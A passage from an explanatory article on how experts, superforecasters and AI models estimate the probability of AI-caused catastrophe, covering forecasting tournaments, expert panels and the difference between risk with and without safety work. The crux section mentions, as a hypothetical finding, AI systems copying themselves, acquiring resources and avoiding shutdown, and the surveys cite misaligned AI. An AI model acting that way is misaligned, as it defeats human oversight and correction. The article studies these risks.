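Companies differ in the same way. NDTV quotes Arun Rao, who teaches at UCLA, as saying that views like Coxon's are common at Anthropic and less so at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that senior employees there tend to be more concerned. This may be because they know more about the danger. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so Anthropic's early employees may have been more worried from the start.

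In the 2023 survey, 85% of the people invited did not take part, and their views may have differed from those of the people who did. If all of them would have given a risk of 1%, including them would lower the mean for the third version of the question from 14.4% to about 3%. That is an extreme assumption, and Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by revealing little about the survey's content in advance. The survey is still better evidence of what AI researchers think than any collection of public statements, because people with striking views are more likely to publish them and journalists are more likely to report them.

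Published estimates can also influence later ones. In a classic experiment on anchoring, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune for people, then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. For a researcher who has often heard "10 to 20%", that range is a far more plausible anchor than a number from a wheel. Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20%, Hinton's 10–20% and Amodei's 25% may therefore be less independent than they look. They could also be similar because the three men know much of the same evidence, and the figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

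In the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median estimate of the chance that superhuman AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. AI changed enormously over those years, and it would be surprising if the good and bad news had canceled out. It seems more likely that many people use 5% to mean "unlikely but serious". Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

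People also have reasons to state an estimate they don't believe. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as a calculated use of fear to advertise Anthropic, weeks before a stock market listing that could value the company at $2 trillion. A frightening estimate makes a product seem powerful, and it might encourage regulations that small competitors cannot afford to follow. But admitting that the company has no plan for controlling its most powerful future products is poor advertising, because it gives investors a reason to stay away and politicians a reason to intervene. Newport responded by endorsing a call to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's products.

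Incentives can lower estimates too. An executive who gives a high figure may alarm customers and invite lawsuits, whereas saying "not zero" commits the company to very little. Former employees such as Irving and Turner are freer to speak, but both want AI development to slow down or pause, and a high estimate supports that case. Although all these people may be sincere, their incentives are a reason to give their arguments more weight than their figures, and to trust an estimate more when the person giving it would have preferred a different answer.

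## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and AI forecasters

People who volunteer a p(doom) choose which event and period it covers, and nobody pays them for being right. Organizers of forecasting tournaments try to fix both problems by asking everyone the same carefully defined questions and rewarding accuracy. They often recruit superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record on short-run questions such as who will win a foreign election or the price of gold next year.

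### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest such exercise on existential risk ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve forecasts, recruited 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interview one of its organizers, who describes four stages:

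1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters formed teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team saw the forecasts of the other teams and could revise its own again.

Every participant estimated the probability of a catastrophe, defined as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and of extinction, defined as the population falling below 5,000. Participants also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. Karger's team spent about six months on the definitions because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had referred to anything from annoyance to extinction.

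For questions with answers by 2030, the organizers set money aside and promised bonuses under a proper scoring rule. This is a formula that gives people the best expected score when they report what they really believe. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes that an event has a 10% chance, and reports a probability of p, can expect a score of

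0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p²

This is 0.09 for an honest answer of 10%, but 0.10 for an answer of 0% and 0.13 for an answer of 30%.

Such bonuses cannot work for forecasts about 2100, because few people care about a small payment that far away and nobody could collect one for correctly predicting extinction. The organizers therefore also used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict what superforecasters and experts will say and earn more for coming close. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend it as a supplement to ordinary scoring. If the group being predicted is good at finding the truth, the best way to predict its answer may be to work out the truth. The choice of group matters, because someone predicting what random passersby think about a hard question might do best by guessing 50%.

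Karger and his colleagues had tested the method on short-run questions with 1,500 members of the public. Participants paid for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as those paid for predicting the outcome, and both groups were more accurate than unpaid participants. But reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters for knowing how their peers think. Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, points out that superforecasters earned higher scores in the tournament because they were better at predicting each other. They are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts.

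The method also had less influence on the headline results than one might expect, because the published medians are mostly participants' own beliefs. Participants gave these separately from their predictions of other people's beliefs and were not paid for them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that most of the money rewarded other things, such as persuasive arguments and correct forecasts of intermediate events.

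### What the two groups predicted

The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for almost every risk. The headline medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the others from Hadshar and Karger. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that row's subject.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
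|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was widest for AI. Their agreement about natural causes suggests that experts do not simply give higher probabilities to every unlikely disaster. The frequency of asteroid impacts is known, so both groups could start from the same evidence.

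The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.1%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Dividing their median for extinction by their median for catastrophe suggests that they expected roughly one AI catastrophe in six to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in fifty.

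The two groups largely agreed that advanced AI was coming. The median expert expected it by 2046 and the median superforecaster by 2060. The groups disagreed far more about its effects. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The median was 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, so a sixfold gap remained even when both groups assumed that the technology would arrive by then.

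The same superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.225% without that assumption, and Hadshar concludes that adding it more than quadrupled their estimate. The comparison is not quite fair, because the later question asked about extinction in general rather than extinction from AI, so part of the increase may come from other dangers.

Some participants doubted that AI could kill everyone, because millions of people live in remote places and hunting them down would take a lot of resources for little gain. Others replied that AI systems might make many attempts and would need to succeed only once. Despite such disagreements, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

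Estimates also varied enormously within each group. In the tournament's published data, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most AI experts gave probabilities between one in a thousand and near certainty. Two randomly chosen superforecasters could easily disagree by more than the two groups' medians do.

Recruitment probably explains some of the gap between the groups. Concern about existential risk is common in the effective altruism movement, and about 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters may not have been typical either, because three declined Karger's invitation on the grounds that the risks were not serious. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend four months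 forecasting them. He calls the experts a convenience sample, so their forecasts can't be taken as the view of experts in general.

### How little the debate changed

The tournament also tested whether participants could persuade one another, with prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. The median AI expert's estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the median superforecaster's fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Karger puts little weight on the change, which may have come from news about AI safety at the time. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

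Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The explanation is plausible, but it applies to skeptics too, because a superforecaster who is wrong about 2100 will not have to face the consequences for their reputation either.

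The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the highest reciprocal scores, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%. This would be a good reason to lower one's estimate if people who are better at predicting opinions are also better at predicting the distant future, but nobody yet knows whether they are.

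### The format of the question

Many people have little feel for very small probabilities. Karger's team asked several hundred members of the public about extinction by 2100, and the median answers were 5% for all causes and 2% for AI. Both lie between the experts' and the superforecasters' medians. The team then asked the same people again in odds, giving examples of rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for all causes and 1 in 30 million for AI. The new AI median was 1/600,000 of the earlier one.

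Examples of known probabilities can make an estimate more accurate. Karger asked Rodriguez, who was interviewing him, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first said less than one in a million. After he told her that lightning kills about one person in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. But examples can also anchor people's answers. When the team repeated the public survey without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability left on the list. They may have had no particular number in mind and meant only that extinction was very unlikely.

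The effect of changing the format does not show that the true risk is one in 30 million, or that the experts' 3% is equally arbitrary. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, though it leaves plenty of room for error. A reader replied that even a much weaker effect would matter. For example, if a change of format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of 1,000, their 3% would become about 1 in 33,000. As of 2024, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters.

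A forecaster's record can do little to settle disagreements about small probabilities. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. So if one forecaster gave each event a 1% chance and another gave each a one-in-a-million chance, seeing none of them happen would not be good evidence that either forecaster was wrong.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

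Participants in the tournament may have failed to persuade each other because they had too many subjects to cover and did not study AI closely enough. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people who were skeptical about the risk from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned experts.

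The participants read background material and debated online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their estimates changed for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Both groups could summarize the other side's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they still disagreed.

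The institute also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

The skeptics' estimates show why even a good crux has so little expected effect. They gave this finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. That rise, multiplied by the chance of the finding, is less than 0.01 percentage points. Even after such a finding, their estimate would be a twentieth of the concerned group's.

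The groups disagreed mostly about the more distant future. Both gave nearly a 90% chance that AI would surpass human thinking in almost all economically important fields by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2045, and the skeptics around 2450. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps.

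Readers of the results disagreed about that last difference. One thought that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely more on theory, because there are no precedents. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that when an argument fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record, this is a strong sign that it is weak. The second reader has a point, but the superforecasters earned their record on questions about the next year or two, where assuming slow change works well.

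The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The skeptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes include more than existential catastrophe, so the estimates are not directly comparable with the 0.12% and 20% for existential catastrophe. At a constant rate, the skeptics' 30% would be about 3.5% per century. The skeptics apparently thought that AI could do great harm, but that most of the danger lay after 2100 or in disasters from which humanity could recover.

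### The first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. Both did far better than a group of educated members of the public, but both had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

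| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events given a 2.3% chance sometimes happen even to a well-calibrated forecaster, so one such surprise is little evidence of bias. Four underestimates are better evidence, but the questions are closely related, and a single mistaken belief about the speed of progress could have caused all four.

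The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts about climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. This limits what the check can show, because a rule that always predicts no change would score well every year until a catastrophe and give no warning of it.

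The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their beliefs about risk by 2100. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust.

The superforecasters' poor record on AI is still some reason to think their estimates of AI risk were too low. They expected the danger to be greater if powerful AI arrived early, and AI has improved faster than they expected. But the experts also underestimated progress, and an accurate forecast about a mathematics test does not guarantee an accurate forecast about whether AI will kill people. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave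 this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### The expert panel of 2026

The tournament's forecasts date from before ChatGPT. The institute collects more recent forecasts through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from their uncertainty about their own answers, and the rest from disagreement between experts.

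The ninth round of questions, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, was about major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts estimated the probability that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Their medians, with the figures for no assumed scenario from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), were:

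| Assumption about AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress therefore multiplies the estimated risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about twelve for 2030. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, and about 30% in the slow one.

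Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. But some thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a smaller AI-driven disaster will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. That is about thirty times their estimate for a global catastrophe by the same year, though either event could be reported as an "AI disaster".

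The difference between the scenarios reflects more than the effect of faster technology, because a forecaster who imagines rapid progress may also imagine an arms race and weak regulation, which would be dangerous by themselves. The institute therefore says that the scenarios only partially identify the extra risk from rapid progress.

The panel has not given a clear probability for the rapid scenario. The institute reported in 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a forum post, pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress. An expert who was certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" and 77% would choose "moderate" would answer 23%, despite seeing no chance that most of the panel would call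 progress rapid. The criticism was correct, and the institute changed its wording, as readers acknowledge in the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

In a later round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects most of the panel to agree by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists. The rapid scenario requires something similar by 2030, which suggests that most of the experts consider it less likely than not.

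### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. It uses four of the highest-scoring models on an index of AI ability. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). AIRO repeats this every week and publishes the median of the four answers.

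On September 10, the models' median probability that AI would cause a global catastrophe was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, the figures for 2050 and 2100 were 8.5% and 19%. When each model assumed faster progress, with AI ability in March 2027 at a level it had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded, the estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%.

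The four models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, which is the average of the middle two answers, so those two must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agreed, while Opus 5's estimate was well below theirs.

The tournament, LEAP and AIRO all asked about a catastrophe that AI causes and that kills about a tenth of humanity or more, so their medians can stand side by side:

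| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The 2026 experts gave lower figures than the 2022 experts, although AI had advanced faster than people expected. Differences in recruitment are a more likely reason than good news about safety, since the 2022 tournament drew heavily on effective altruists. The AI models' figures are very close to those of the 2022 experts. This could be a coincidence, but models that search the web for evidence on catastrophic risk may well find the tournament's results and adjust their answers toward them. If so, the agreement is not independent support for either set of figures.

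The institute introduces AIRO by contrasting LEAP's 2% with Dario Amodei's 25%. It describes Amodei's figure as a chance of extinction, but he did not limit it to extinction.

The main reason to trust AIRO is that AI models have become good at forecasting. The institute compares them with people on ForecastBench, a test whose questions come partly from data series such as share prices and partly from prediction markets. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. A month later, *AIA Forecaster* described a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The system did worse than the market consensus on a harder set of questions, but combining its forecasts with the consensus did better than the consensus alone.

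By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions, which more often require judgment about unusual events.

The comparison relies on predictions that superforecasters made in 2024. The institute uses statistics to extend their results to later questions, which it admits becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in their reputation, but the objection is fair. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*,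 some superforecasters add that questions with plenty of data and letting AI developers make many attempts both favor machines. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier comparisons, found that none had ruled out statistical noise or the possibility that a system had seen the answers. The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in the fall of 2026.

A further problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on market questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten that price by August 11, and that 442 had done worse. A system can therefore match superforecasters on these questions largely by staying close to the price. It could not do this for human extinction, because anyone who bet correctly on extinction could never collect, so the market price would not be meaningful.

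Two of the four models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so they may share training data and mistakes, and their developers could influence how they discuss the dangers of AI. AIRO will also replace models as better ones appear. If its estimate for 2050 rises from 6% to 8% after such a change, the cause could be worse news or just a new model that tends to give higher estimates. Comparing successive answers from the same model would help show which.

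AIRO is still useful for tracking how estimates respond to events, since the same question can be repeated every week without fatiguing human forecasters. The institute calls it a supplement to human forecasts, which is about right. The tournament found no link between accuracy on short-term questions and any particular view of the risk by 2100, so even if the models were now the world's best short-term forecasters, that would not by itself support their estimates of the risk.

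## Estimates with and without safety work

Most published estimates are forecasts of what will actually happen, so they include the expected effect of future safety work. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 has to guess how much safety research companies will do, which laws governments will pass and how well both will work. The 5% therefore doesn't show how dangerous AI would be if nobody tried to make it safe. The forecaster might think the risk would then be 6%, or 60%. LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios don't show the risk without safety work either, because they fix the speed of AI progress but each expert still has to guess how much safety work goes with it.

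### Three probabilities

Let C be an existential catastrophe from some technology, and S the claim that people do adequate safety work on it. There are three probabilities to keep apart:

- P(C|S), the risk with adequate safety work
- P(C|not S), the risk without it
- P(C), the overall risk, which is what people usually report

The law of total probability links them:

P(C) = P(C|S) × P(S) + P(C|not S) × P(not S)

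Suppose there is a 70% chance that people do the work, which leaves a risk of 2%, and a 30% chance that they do none, which leaves a risk of 40%. The overall risk is then

0.02 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.134

or 13.4%. About nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that nobody does the work.

Two people can agree on both conditional risks, 2% and 40%, and still report very different totals:

| Chance of adequate safety work | Overall risk |
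|---|---|
| 95% | 3.9% |
| 70% | 13.4% |
| 20% | 32.4% |

Someone who trusts companies to do safety work might report 3.9%, and someone who expects a reckless race might report 32.4%. They disagree only about how people will behave, although they would seem to disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

People who estimate the same total risk can also disagree about whether safety work helps. Someone who thinks the risk is 13.4% whatever anyone does considers safety work useless. In the example with the same total, raising the chance of adequate safety work by one percentage point lowers the overall risk by 0.38 points.

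A definition of "adequate" safety work has to describe what people do, not how things turn out. If "adequate" meant "enough to prevent a catastrophe", the probability of catastrophe given adequate safety work, P(C|S), would be zero by definition, and an estimate of it would be uninformative. A usable definition might be that developers spend a fifth of their research budgets on safety.

The phrase "without safety work" is just as ambiguous, because estimates usually leave out only part of the work. Cotra, for instance, still assumed a basic safety effort in her argument.

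### Estimates by specialists

Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century assumes that humanity will take significant steps to reduce the danger. If people carry on as usual, he thinks the risk is about one in three. He compares the two cases to Russian roulette with one bullet in the revolver and with two, and thinks a good enough response could remove both bullets.

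The one in six estimate is consistent with different views of humanity's response. One person could reach it by assigning a 50% chance to a response that removes nearly all the risk and a 50% chance to no serious response. Another could be certain that humanity will respond, but expect the response to remove only half the risk. The first person should try to make a response more likely, and the second should try to make it more effective.

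In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked about AI alone. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on its long-term risks, mostly at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centers, and 44 replied. Both questions asked for the probability that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, but they gave different causes:

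| Cause | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does too little technical AI safety research | 20% | About 30% |
| AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | About 40% |

In the question about research, respondents directly estimated how much of the risk more work could remove. Bensinger told them to compare the actual future with that of a similar world that made an enormous effort. For example, 10,000 top researchers might be emulated on computers and work together for what felt to them like 200 years before advanced AI arrived. The answer is therefore roughly the overall risk minus the risk that would remain after such an effort. It doesn't show how high the risk would be with no safety research, or how much a realistic increase in research would help.

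Several respondents gave a much higher probability to existential risk from unintended AI behavior than from too little research. One answered 66% and 26%, explaining that developers might apply a solution badly, safe systems might be unable to compete with unsafe ones, or the problem might have no solution. More research might not help in any of these cases.

The survey's results depend heavily on who answered. On the question about unintended behavior, the mean was 80% among respondents who said they worked at MIRI and about 21% among those at OpenAI. Bensinger had expected at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organizations to put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%, but only 58% of the respondents from those organizations who identified themselves as technical or strategy researchers answered above 10% on the question about research.

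Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, surveyed a similar but broader group in August 2020, and 75 of the 135 people invited replied. The respondents' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI was only 10%, although the question also covered war and deliberate misuse. The answer format may partly explain the lower figure, because respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%.

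Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also asked which kind of catastrophe was most likely if AI caused one. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. Much of the other half went to scenarios that technical research on AI's goals would do little to prevent, such as a war between humans that AI made worse.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, gave a more optimistic estimate in August 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), an interviewer asked him how likely things were to go well by default, without "additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Shah answered "80 to 90%, 90%, maybe", and immediately worried that 90% was too confident.

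The remaining 10% risk still assumes some safety work. AI Impacts summarizes the estimate as assuming no extra intervention from "current longtermists", people who are especially concerned about humanity's long-term future. But Shah expected ordinary AI developers to notice problems and fix them properly, partly because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. His estimate covers only extinction by AI systems that work against humans. It excludes, for example, a gradual transfer of power to AI, which he considered possible.

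Shah was optimistic mainly because he thought AI would probably improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically. If AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70% or more, though he trusted that number even less. That is consistent with an overall risk of 10% only if he gave such a jump at most a one-in-seven chance. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Shah, who now leads work on artificial general intelligence safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said he still expected people to see problems coming.

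### Two studies of safeguards

Other researchers have asked the same experts about a world with more safeguards and a world with fewer. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

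They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organizations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The average probability of catastrophic harm within five years fell for each of these risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
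|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |

The figures for "catastrophic harm" that Scribner reproduces come from this study's business-as-usual scenario. "Catastrophic" could mean either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. The comparison is most useful for showing that experts expect ordinary precautions to reduce the risk by roughly half. Even this is uncertain, because Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations so briefly that experts may have imagined different policies. People asked to imagine extra precautions are also likely to give a lower number, even if they don't know how the precautions would work.

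Anyone using these figures has to decide which scenario is closer to reality. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which examines how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses the business-as-usual figures because it found that companies rarely acknowledge the risks. This finding is reasonable evidence about large companies in general, but weaker evidence about the few that develop the most capable models.

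The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) asked about a single danger and specified the safeguards. (LLM stands for large language model.) The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, whether by accident or on purpose. These are the experts' medians:

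| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Major economies would also require companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures removed about nine-tenths of the added risk. If the yearly risks stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12% without the safeguards and 4% with them.

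This comparison is the clearest because the experts considered the same AI capability with and without named safeguards. But the epidemic in question could be thousands of times smaller than one that kills a tenth of humanity, and safeguards that stop amateurs might not stop a government laboratory.

Most participants in the study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecast was right, estimates of the risk in 2028 should then have been closer to 1.5% than 0.3%. Yet when the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters, their median was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. These forecasters were a different group from the study's participants, and some may not have known about o3's result. Still, the survey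 is a reason to doubt that people's forecasts about a hypothetical situation match what they will believe if it happens.

The later survey accompanied a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 153 beginners spent eight weeks on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from mid-2025, including some without their biosecurity safeguards. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

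After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters said they would raise it to 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded in a repeat of the trial with newer models. The trial is good evidence about beginners using the models of 2025, but much weaker evidence about trained biologists or the far more capable models of late 2026.

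### Why a conditional risk is not an effect

Subtracting the risk with safety work from the risk without it can give a badly wrong estimate of the work's benefit, because people do not decide at random how much safety work to do. For example, they may neglect safety because a technology looks harmless.

Suppose a technology is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and safety work halves the risk in both cases:

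| Technology | Risk without safety work | Risk with safety work | Chance that people do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to control | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| Easy to control | 2% | 1% | 10% |

If people do safety work, the technology is probably hard to control, and the risk is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 1% = 18.1%. If they don't, it is probably easy to control, and the risk is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%. Safety work halves the risk whether the technology is hard or easy to control, but comparing the two totals makes it seem to triple the risk. For the same reason, people who take heart medicine may have more heart attacks than people who don't, even if the medicine works.

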